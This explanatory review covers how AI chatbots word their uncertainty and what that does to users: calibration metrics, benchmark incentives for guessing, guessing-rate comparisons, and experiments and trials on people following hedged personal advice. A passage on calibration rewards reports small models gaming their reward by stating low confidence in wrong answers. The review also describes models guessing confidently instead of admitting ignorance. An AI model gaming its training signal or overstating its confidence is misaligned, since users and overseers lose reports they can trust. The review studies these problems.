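Suppose a model uses "almost certainly" in 100 answers, and 70 of them are right. If readers take "almost certainly" to mean a 95% chance of being right, the gap is 25 percentage points. Suppose it uses "I think" in another 100 answers, which readers take to mean a 60% chance, and 55 of those are right. The gap for that group is 5 points. Each group contains half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.15, or 15 points.

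The result depends on what readers think the words mean. If they took "almost certainly" to mean 85%, the first gap would shrink to 15 points even with the same answers. Terranova and colleagues therefore asked up to ten people per language to give a lowest and a highest probability for each of 80 worded answers. English speakers' ranges averaged about 23 points wide, and two people sometimes gave ranges for the same phrase that did not overlap.

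Researchers also measure how often a model gives a correct answer higher confidence than an incorrect one, because a model can have a low calibration error without its confidence being useful. If a model added "I'm 70% sure" to every answer and 70% of its answers were right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the user could not tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Why training can reward a confident guess

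In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a widely used open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has little basis for getting one right if it appears only once. Their mathematical analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

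Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers compete on mostly discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses scores higher. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four of the best-known tests give no credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues published a later version of their argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

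A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points and the chance of being right is p, guessing pays only when

**p − (1 − p) × k > 0, or p > k ÷ (1 + k)**

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9 points, only if it is more than 90% sure. The penalty should probably be much higher for advice on lowering a dose than for a quiz question.

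Personal advice usually can't be checked against a correct answer, so developers rely more on people's ratings of it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings become more likely to produce such answers.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models moderate credit for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Rewarding models for stating their confidence accurately is harder. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that some reward schemes gave models credit for wrong answers if they stated low confidence. Small models trained under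 these schemes declined more questions, which counted as wrong answers, and earned credit by reporting low confidence in them. A scheme designed to remove this incentive prevented the behaviour.

### Whether hedges track internal confidence

A model might use "perhaps" differently from most people but consistently, so a careful user could learn how to interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure. To measure the internal confidence of each sentence, they collected further answers to the same question and used another model to find the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this share over all sentences with a particular hedge to get the confidence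 behind that hedge.

Within one set of questions, each hedge matched a fairly stable level of internal confidence. The average confidence for a hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences to within 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied these averages to a different set of questions, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 to 26. A user who had learned what "probably" meant in a model's answers about history could not safely assume it meant the same in answers about medicine.

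The different hedges also reflected nearly the same level of confidence. The models' internal confidence in single sentences generally ranged from 0% to 100%, but the averages for different hedges were close together. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newer models tested, these averages varied by only about 8% of their mean. If the mean were 80%, the average for a typical hedge would be about six percentage points away from it.

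Liu and Cohan then checked whether each model's hedges ranked in the same order across sets of questions. In the table, 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The first column of results includes "no hedge" in the ranking, and the second leaves it out.

| Model | Ranking with unhedged sentences | Ranking of hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
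| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

In four of these five models, much of the apparent consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Whether a model hedges is therefore much more informative than whether it chooses "probably" or "possibly". These results may make ordinary chatbots look better than they are, because the researchers had asked for hedges. The study also compares wording with the model's consistency, not with the truth.

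### Wording a known risk

Sometimes the model has the relevant number and only needs to put it into words, such as when a user asks about a side effect that researchers have measured. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this step with nine models, mostly small open ones plus GPT-5.4. Each model received 100 numbers that simulated the output of a risk prediction program. It had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was.

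A 5% risk is equally low whether it is estimated from 50 patients or 950, but the estimate from 950 is more certain. The researchers varied both the level of risk and the certainty of the estimate, and placed the predictions in six settings, including cancer, severe drug allergy and restaurant recommendations. They repeated each prompt ten times.

The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers. A model might call one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". The models did considerably worse on certainty than on likelihood, and changing only the setting could change the result. When the researchers supplied the exact values instead of having the models work them out, the setting mattered less but the mismatch remained, so the main difficulty was in choosing the words.

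Consistency could make such mistakes harder to notice, because someone who asks twice to check the answer will probably get the same misleading phrase both times. A real chatbot could avoid part of the problem by quoting the figure, which the fixed list of phrases did not allow.

### Percentages, hedges and languages

Terranova and colleagues compared several ways of getting a model to state its own confidence as a percentage, which is different from quoting a figure from a medical trial. They tested 23 versions of open models, none with more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi.

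Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then hedges, and lastly stated percentages. When stating percentages, the models favoured multiples of five, and some gave less than 25% confidence in an answer to a four-option question, even though a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right.

This order did not hold for open questions, where the hedges had a calibration error of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for internal probabilities. Both errors are very large, since 0.49 means that confidence and accuracy were 49 percentage points apart on average. The models tested had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, and calibration generally improved with size, so larger commercial models may do better.

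Confidence was best calibrated in English, and the difference was statistically significant for every other language except French. Language was still linked to calibration after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A Hindi speaker may therefore get a less accurate answer than an English speaker who asks the same question, and a less reliable indication of how far to trust it.

Readers' interpretations varied by language too. Italian and Hindi speakers took weakly worded answers to be more confident than speakers of most other languages did, and Japanese speakers took strongly worded answers to be less confident. Some of this variation may come from the phrases themselves, because GPT-5 mini wrote them in each language and native speakers did not check all of them before the study.

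### How often current models guess

A model can also avoid a confident mistake by declining to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of this by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including health and law, each with one short answer. The model has no web search, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The company calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

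**guessing rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)**

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports how often a model gave a wrong answer among the questions it did not answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Because the rate excludes questions answered correctly, it does not mean that 59% of all Astra's answers were wrong.

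Guessing rates differ greatly between companies. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of Fable's answers were wrong, and its guessing rate was about 57%. The table converts these results into approximate counts per 1,000 questions. Its last column shows correct answers as a share of correct and wrong answers combined.

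| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Guessing rate | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 87% |

Fable has a higher guessing rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it gets more questions right. Compared with Argon, it answers 310 more questions correctly but also gives about 100 more wrong answers. Someone who can check the answers, like the woman with a family doctor, may prefer Fable. A model that declines to answer more often could be safer for the girl, who checks with nobody.

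The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 250 wrong and declines the other 250. Its rate is 250 out of 500, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 100 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 250 wrong answers, but the number of questions it fails to answer correctly falls to 400, so the rate rises to 62.5%. This may explain part of the increase from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

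Guessing has declined over the longer term, at least in OpenAI's models. In the original test in 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a guessing rate of 81%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so results from before and after are not strictly comparable.

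These rates don't describe everyday use, where a chatbot can often search the web and users seldom tell it to decline to answer when unsure. The scoring also doesn't account for hedging, so a wrong answer that begins with "I'm not sure, but" counts the same as one that begins with "certainly".

### Rewriting an answer to fit its accuracy

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, propose a method that leaves the model unchanged and edits its hedges afterwards. The version that worked best has four steps:

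1. The system asks the model the same question 20 times and groups the answers by meaning. If 18 of the 20 agree, the initial confidence is 90%.
2. It corrects this figure using questions with known answers. If answers with 90% agreement have been right only about 70% of the time, it lowers 90% to about 70%.
3. It searches a list of hedges, each stored with the range of confidence that readers are likely to take from it, and selects the five that fit the corrected figure best.
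4. A second model rewrites the original answer with the help of these hedges.

The second step uses a curve with two adjustable numbers, w and b, which the system chooses to fit the known answers:

**log(new ÷ (1 − new)) = w × log(old ÷ (1 − old)) + b**

When b is 0, any w between 0 and 1 moves the confidence towards 50%. If w is 0.4, for example, a confidence of 90% becomes 71%, and 99% becomes 86%.

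Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models and three sets of questions. It reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on average when the correction came from the same set of questions, and by 30% to 62% when it came from a different one. It worked better than telling the model to hedge. These are relative reductions, so an error of 40 points might still be 20 afterwards.

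The main weakness is that the researchers used three AI models in place of human readers, both to build the list of hedges and to judge the rewritten answers. They checked the models against people's ratings, but did not show the rewritten answers to people who had a decision to make. Generating 20 answers to every question would also be expensive for a company with a billion users.

### Advice without a single right answer

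All these measures of accuracy require known correct answers, and much personal advice has none. Nobody can mark "you should probably leave him" as correct, even years later, because nobody knows how the other choice would have turned out. A company could calibrate a model's confidence in the factual parts of personal advice, such as how often people relapse after stopping an antidepressant. But the recommendation also depends on what the person values and what help she has.

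Calibration is also an average over everyone who gets the answer. In the earlier made-up example, the reply about antidepressants had a 5% chance of being wrong for the woman and a 40% chance for the girl. If half the people asking were like the woman and half like the girl, the reply would be right for 77.5% of them. If readers took "probably" to mean about 78%, the wording would be well calibrated for the group but too cautious for the woman and much too confident for the girl. A calibration test would miss this unless it separated users by their circumstances.

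Even a hedge that suits the person can mislead her if she applies it to the wrong part of the answer. In "you can probably stop, but lower the dose over several weeks", "probably" applies only to stopping. The girl might think it also applies to the slow reduction, and decide that several weeks is only a suggestion.

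## Experiments on how readers respond to hedged and confident answers

How sure the reply sounds to the girl may affect whether she asks somebody before changing her dose. Researchers measure such effects by showing people hedged and confident versions of the same answer and comparing what they do with it. Most of the questions are factual, as in the tests of models.

### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 404 people in the US answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Three of the four groups also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from Microsoft Copilot's replies, and half of them were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers began with doubt, expressed in the first person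 for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the internet.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
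| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |

Compared with no hedges, first-person doubt significantly lowered agreement and confidence and raised accuracy. Impersonal doubt showed differences in the same direction, but they were small enough to be due to chance. People who saw the first-person version more often attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations (21% against 7%), while those who saw the impersonal version more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Someone who blames the question may still assume that the AI has made the best available guess.

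Accuracy probably improved partly because people checked hedged answers more often. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so some right answers had hedges. This table shows how often people answered correctly when the AI's answer had a hedge and when it didn't, split by whether the AI was right.

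| Kind of doubt | AI right: no hedge → hedge | AI wrong: no hedge → hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

Hedges helped more on wrong answers than they hurt on right ones, but this AI was wrong half the time. With a more accurate AI, more of the random hedges would fall on right answers. They improve readers' accuracy overall only if

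**share of answers that are wrong × gain > share that are right × loss**

First-person doubt raises readers' accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 3.0 points when the AI is right. Adding such hedges at random therefore helps only if the AI is wrong more than 26% of the time, while the threshold for impersonal doubt is about 43%. If the effects stayed the same size and the AI were right 90% of the time, random first-person hedges would make readers about 2 points less accurate, and impersonal ones about 9 points. These thresholds are rough because the breakdown was exploratory.

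Occasional hedges may also have made people more careful with the system in general, a benefit the calculation leaves out. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge.

### What readers think the model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in their answers, whereas the previous experiment used doubt unrelated to the model's internal confidence. The study's 301 participants read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

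The models' internal probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75–78% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right answer only 59–60% of the time. Most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful therefore did not reach readers. People also generally overestimated how accurate the answers were.

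In a second experiment, the researchers varied both the stated confidence and the length of the explanations. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest contained only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. People had more confidence in the longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long reply about antidepressants may therefore seem more reliable than a short one, even if the extra paragraphs add no support for the advice.

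Wording can close part of the gap. Steyvers and colleagues selected cases from the second experiment in which an explanation's stated confidence happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated than those of readers given ordinary explanations, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

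The likely reason is that they had no better information to rely on. People gave the model's answer in 82% of responses to the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The people in Kim and colleagues' experiment could look things up, which may explain why doubt improved their answers. A hedge could similarly lead the 45-year-old woman to ask her doctor, but the girl might be left with a doubtful answer and nobody to ask. The hedge would help her more if it came with a source of advice she was willing to use.

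### Where the doubt is placed

A chatbot that hedged only when it was wrong would avoid the drawbacks of random hedges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared this ideal case with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. In the study, 210 UK adults read recorded exchanges from a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24 similar ones, without the person seeing its choice. The participants judged whether the AI had chosen correctly and said whether they would accept the move. The AI was right in about 36% of cases.

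Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages:

| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |
| Precise description of the chosen piece added | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
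| Description, plus hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. A precise description helped, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. The researchers then added hedges to about half of the wrong moves, and acceptance of those moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right moves went from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board.

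No chatbot can place hedges this way, because that would require knowing which of its answers were wrong. The last version in the table is closer to what a company could build. It added a hedge whenever GPT-4.1's estimates of which piece the person meant were spread widely enough over several pieces. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong. Random placement would have done almost as well, since about 64% of all the moves were wrong.

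The two hedged versions sounded about equally unsure. People correctly accepted or rejected about 56% of moves when given the description alone. Hedges on wrong moves raised this to about 67%, while the model's own hedges left it at about 54%.

The individual moves show why. The model's own hedges lowered acceptance of wrong moves from 57% to 41%, and of right moves from 87% to 49%. For someone who judged all 42 hedged moves, this works out as

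**29 × 0.16 ≈ 5 mistakes avoided, and 13 × 0.38 ≈ 5 right moves lost**

Adding hedges of the same quality would increase both numbers. Moving hedges from right moves to wrong ones would increase the first and reduce the second, so where the hedges go matters more than how many there are. The exact balance is uncertain because the 16-point fall could be due to chance, and the researchers did not separately test the fall on the 13 right moves.

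Readers may also take a missing hedge as reassurance. When shown the model's own hedges, they accepted wrong moves that it had not hedged 62% of the time, slightly more often than with the description alone (56%).

Newer models still had trouble placing hedges correctly in this puzzle. In GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, uncertainty was higher for a wrong move than for a right one only 55–66% of the time. Hedges might be easier to place on factual questions, where Steyvers and colleagues found 75–78% with older models. They would probably be harder to place on advice that is wrong only for a particular person, because the model may assign high confidence to a reply that suits most people.

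### Scores, highlighted words and sources

A product can also show uncertainty without changing the answer's wording. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted Kim and colleagues' design for 192 people and used uncertainty estimates from GPT-4o mini instead of random hedges. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the uncertain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty estimates.

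None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. They answered 66% of the questions correctly without a display and 62–65% with one. Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When people saw scores for each step, they clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web less.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer instead of looking for outside evidence. That would be reasonable if the scores were accurate, but models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The researchers deliberately kept these overconfident errors because current methods produce them. A detailed display of uncertainty is meant to encourage people to check the answer, but they can end up relying on the display instead.

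A hedge may prompt readers to check an answer's sources. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a small 2025 pilot that combined "I'm not sure" with citations that either supported the answer or were unrelated to it. People opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. The hedge lowered adoption of the answer from 60% to 50% when the citation was unrelated, and from 63% to 57% when it supported the answer.

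Opening the source seemed to matter most. When people opened an answer's source, they adopted the answer 58% of the time if the source matched it and 16% of the time if the source was unrelated. But the pilot had only six participants, so these figures justify at most a larger experiment. An answer with an unrelated citation can still be correct. Half of the answers in the pilot were correct, and Sohn and colleagues do not report how often people adopted those.

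### Should chatbots simply hedge more?

The main evidence for more hedging is Kim and colleagues' finding that expressing doubt in the first person reduced overreliance. A common objection is that people ignore general disclaimers, but the evidence for this is mixed. There is stronger evidence for a second common objection, that unwarranted doubt turns people away from good advice. A third is that people prefer confident answers, though this depends on the wording.

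A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" is the same for every answer, so at best it makes people more careful overall. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that readers generally found advisory texts credible regardless of the disclaimer condition, with an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5. Readers rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25 out of 5 on average, though individual ratings varied widely.

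A 2024 classroom experiment suggests that disclaimers can reduce the harm from poor AI advice. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computer science students at a Canadian university access to a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment. For some students, every reply ended with a reminder to check it. The tutor often gave poor help with the first question, and students who revised their answers after using it lost marks on average. Those who saw the reminder lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for the others. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

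Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort measure but warn that their effect may wear off. The students in their study used the tutor for a single assignment, whereas a regular chatbot user may see the same warning thousands of times.

Records of everyday use suggest that uncertain wording in a reply makes little difference to what people write next. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 exchanges in which a user responded to something that could be checked. When a reply contained uncertain wording, the ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to those who carried on was 10% higher. The ratio of users who disputed the answer to those who carried on was 4% higher. The wording may not be the cause of these differences, since models hedge more on some questions than on others. The records also don't show whether users checked elsewhere,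 so they may understate the effect.

Hedging correct answers does measurable harm. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, impersonal hedges on correct answers reduced people's accuracy by about 12 points, and in the puzzle study, acceptance of correct moves fell even more. This could be dangerous in health advice, because a company that hedges everything to protect itself would make people less likely to follow its safest advice as well as its worst.

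People who saw first-person doubt were less willing to use the AI again (an average of 2.91 on a five-point scale) than people who saw no hedges (3.25). One participant called the AI "very non-committal". Impersonal doubt did not reduce willingness to use the AI again (3.36), but it also did less to prevent mistakes. A company that chose its wording by user satisfaction might therefore pick wording that prevents fewer mistakes.

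This evidence covers what people said after one session, and it doesn't show that they would leave a product that hedged well. The students in Bo and colleagues' study also wanted more information about reliability, such as a percentage for each answer, although some wanted their instructors or the tool's makers to guarantee its accuracy so that students would not have to check the answers themselves.

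People may follow advice even when they doubt it. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants set up computer security with help from a chatbot that gave some bad advice. Most of those who distrusted the chatbot still followed at least one set of bad instructions. One of the chatbot's strongest critics followed its bad advice on setting up a firewall.

One reason may be that people find it harder to go without an answer once they have been given one, even a doubtful one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer difficult questions. Without AI, they declined 36% of the time in one comparison and 44% in another. When they could ask an AI, they almost never declined. "I'm not sure, but you can probably stop" still gives the girl something to act on. If the model has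 no good basis for an answer, leaving out the guess may protect her better than hedging it.

Other design choices besides hedging can also make people more selective about the advice they follow. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested different framings of a chatbot with community health workers in India. On clear-cut questions, the workers trusted 91% of the right advice from a version associated with the health department and followed only 9% of its wrong advice. The paper attributes this selectivity partly to an interface that slowed the workers down. Slowing people down could make them think without casting doubt on any particular answer, but it might work less well for people without a health worker's training.

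### From quiz questions to personal decisions

The experiments show that people notice doubt in an answer and that it can change what they do. They also suggest that readers are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones without help, which is probably true of personal advice too. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), people imagined themselves as patients and rated how likely they were to follow a reply. The average rating was 3.85 out of 5 for inaccurate AI replies and 3.68 for doctors' replies, and the difference was not significant.

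The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. The AI was wrong in half the cases in Kim and colleagues' experiment and in almost two thirds of those in the puzzle study, far more often than a current chatbot would be on most ordinary health questions. Kim and colleagues also warn that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. Someone worried about her health might check more carefully or might accept whatever answer she was hoping for.

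People seeking personal advice also often get less feedback than participants in experiments. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that people can learn how to interpret an AI's confidence, even when it is misleading at first, by repeatedly seeing where the AI was right or wrong. A user who asks once whether to leave her husband gets no such feedback. Even with medication, the outcome may come weeks later and have several possible causes.

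*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a donation decision, which, unlike a quiz question, has no correct answer. Participants discussed the donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice, and then made a choice with real money at stake. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. The experiment did not compare hedged and confident wording, but it shows that people can trust an adviser more without deciding differently. Trust ratings are therefore weak evidence of how a hedge would affect a personal choice.

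The participants in the main wording experiments were also adults, and most judged single answers from an unfamiliar chatbot. A 15-year-old who has confided in the same assistant for months might read "I'm not sure" as honesty and trust the rest of the reply more, or might trust it less. These experiments cannot show which is more likely.

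## Trials in which people received personal advice from AI

People lose very little by trusting a wrong answer in a quiz, so to study advice with real consequences, researchers have let people discuss their own health, work or relationships with a chatbot and then asked what they did and how they felt. Most researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot, so that any differences between the groups would probably come from the versions rather than from who chose each one.

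### Following advice after one conversation

Luettgau and colleagues ran their UK trial in July 2025 with 2,302 adults, who broadly matched the UK population. Each person picked health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about a problem in that area. Most of them then discussed the problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

The researchers varied three things in the model's instructions: whether they emphasised safety or barely mentioned it, whether they asked for specific steps or general advice, and whether they included the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem, or no information about the person. This made eight versions, so the researchers could test each factor by comparing one half of the advice group with the other. A ninth group, the control, chatted with the model about hobbies and interests.

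About 95% of the participants came back two to three weeks later. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The hobby group's rate shows how readily people act on a chatbot's suggestions when little is at stake, so only the 16-point difference reflects anything specific to personal advice. Of the three factors, only personal details reliably changed the rate in the advice groups, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%.

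The researchers had an AI model rate how consequential, how hard to reverse and how time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was. These ratings barely predicted whether people followed the advice. Even when the stakes were high or very high, more than 60% said they had. The severity of the problem mattered somewhat more. People followed advice most often on moderately severe problems, but 62% still followed it on the most severe ones.

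In the formula for expected harm, a lower rate of following high-stakes advice could offset its greater severity, but this evidence suggests that people follow it almost as often as low-stakes advice. However, participants chose their own problems, mostly fairly minor ones, and those who raised serious problems may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The trial has two larger limits. First, nobody checked whether people had done what they reported. They may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers, and "following" advice could mean anything from taking a walk to leaving a job. This probably inflates the rates in every group, so the differences between groups are more trustworthy than the 75.6% figure. Second, the trial did not study people in crisis. Participants came from the general population, had one conversation, and knew to treat the advice with caution. A 15-year-old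 managing her own medication over several months is far outside what the trial covered.

### How often the model drafted harmful advice

Participants in the UK trial never saw the model's worst advice, because a second AI model screened every message first. The researchers had trained it on about 6,000 pieces of advice graded by doctors, career coaches, relationship counsellors and other professionals. It correctly distinguished safe from harmful advice in 96% of test cases. When it flagged a message, the system generated a new one.

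After the trial, the researchers read the flagged drafts and judged that 0.09% of all the model's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or 0.96%, would have received at least one of these messages. The share of people is higher than the share of messages because each conversation contained many messages.

Regular users would have many more chances to receive such a message. If every conversation carried an independent risk of 0.96%, the chance of at least one potentially harmful message in 50 conversations would be

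**1 − (1 − 0.0096)⁵⁰ ≈ 38%**

The true figure could be much lower for most people if harmful replies cluster around a few topics or users.

The safety instructions did not measurably reduce harmful drafts, but only 22 people were affected, so the trial could have detected only a very large reduction. The label "harmful" was also uncertain because the professionals who graded the training examples often disagreed. They judged advice against accepted professional practice, so the filter trained on their grades may have missed advice that was sound in general but unsuitable for a particular person. Such advice was the main risk for vulnerable clients in the tests by Kempermann and colleagues.

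### The break-even point for personal details

Personal details have to make unsuitable advice rarer, or more people will follow it. The earlier estimate of the necessary reduction, about 5%, assumes that people follow unsuitable advice as often as advice in general. It comes from the two rates in the UK trial:

**1 − 73.6 ÷ 77.7 ≈ 5%**

For example, if 100 out of 1,000 people received unsuitable advice without personal details, about 74 of them would follow it. With personal details, the number receiving unsuitable advice would have to fall to about 95 to keep the number following it at 74. Given the trial's margin of error, the required reduction could be between 0.3% and 10%.

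The assumption that people follow good and bad advice equally often is untested. The trial filtered out the worst advice, so its figures show how people respond to mostly harmless advice. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026), summarised in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it came with poor reasons, so they may reject some bad advice. But personal details could make a poor suggestion seem to fit the person, and then the required reduction in unsuitable advice would be larger. For instance, if details raised the share of unsuitable advice that people followed from 40% to 50%, they would have to cut the amount of such advice by 20% to offset the increase.

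The UK trial was too small to show clearly whether details improve advice by 5%. The rate of harmful drafts did not differ between versions, but only about ten people in each half of the sample were affected, so a 5% reduction would have meant half a person fewer. Kempermann and colleagues found that advice improved when they added facts about highly vulnerable clients. That improvement could well exceed the break-even point, although their safety scores cannot be converted into a share of unsuitable answers. Memory profiles can also make models agree with users too readily, which would increase the share of unsuitable advice.

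### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

The UK trial gave the model its information in advance. Akbulut and her colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested memory that builds up between conversations. In their trial, 992 people discussed set relationship topics, including boundaries and how people show affection, with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions. The second group's chatbot received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life, habits and personality. The third group's chatbot received no information about them.

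People rated both personalised versions as much more tailored to them. But they felt no closer to these chatbots than the third group did to theirs, and did not find them more competent or useful. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose in every group over the five days, so repeated use mattered more than personalisation. Most trials of a single conversation cannot measure the effect of repeated use.

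After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less receptive to its advice than people with a plain one. The gap was about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, and it narrowed over the week. On that first day, the version with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on and differed from the plain version only in its instructions on how to personalise, so the instructions probably caused the gap in that group. Jain and colleagues suspected a similar cause when they found that memory profiles made models more agreeable.

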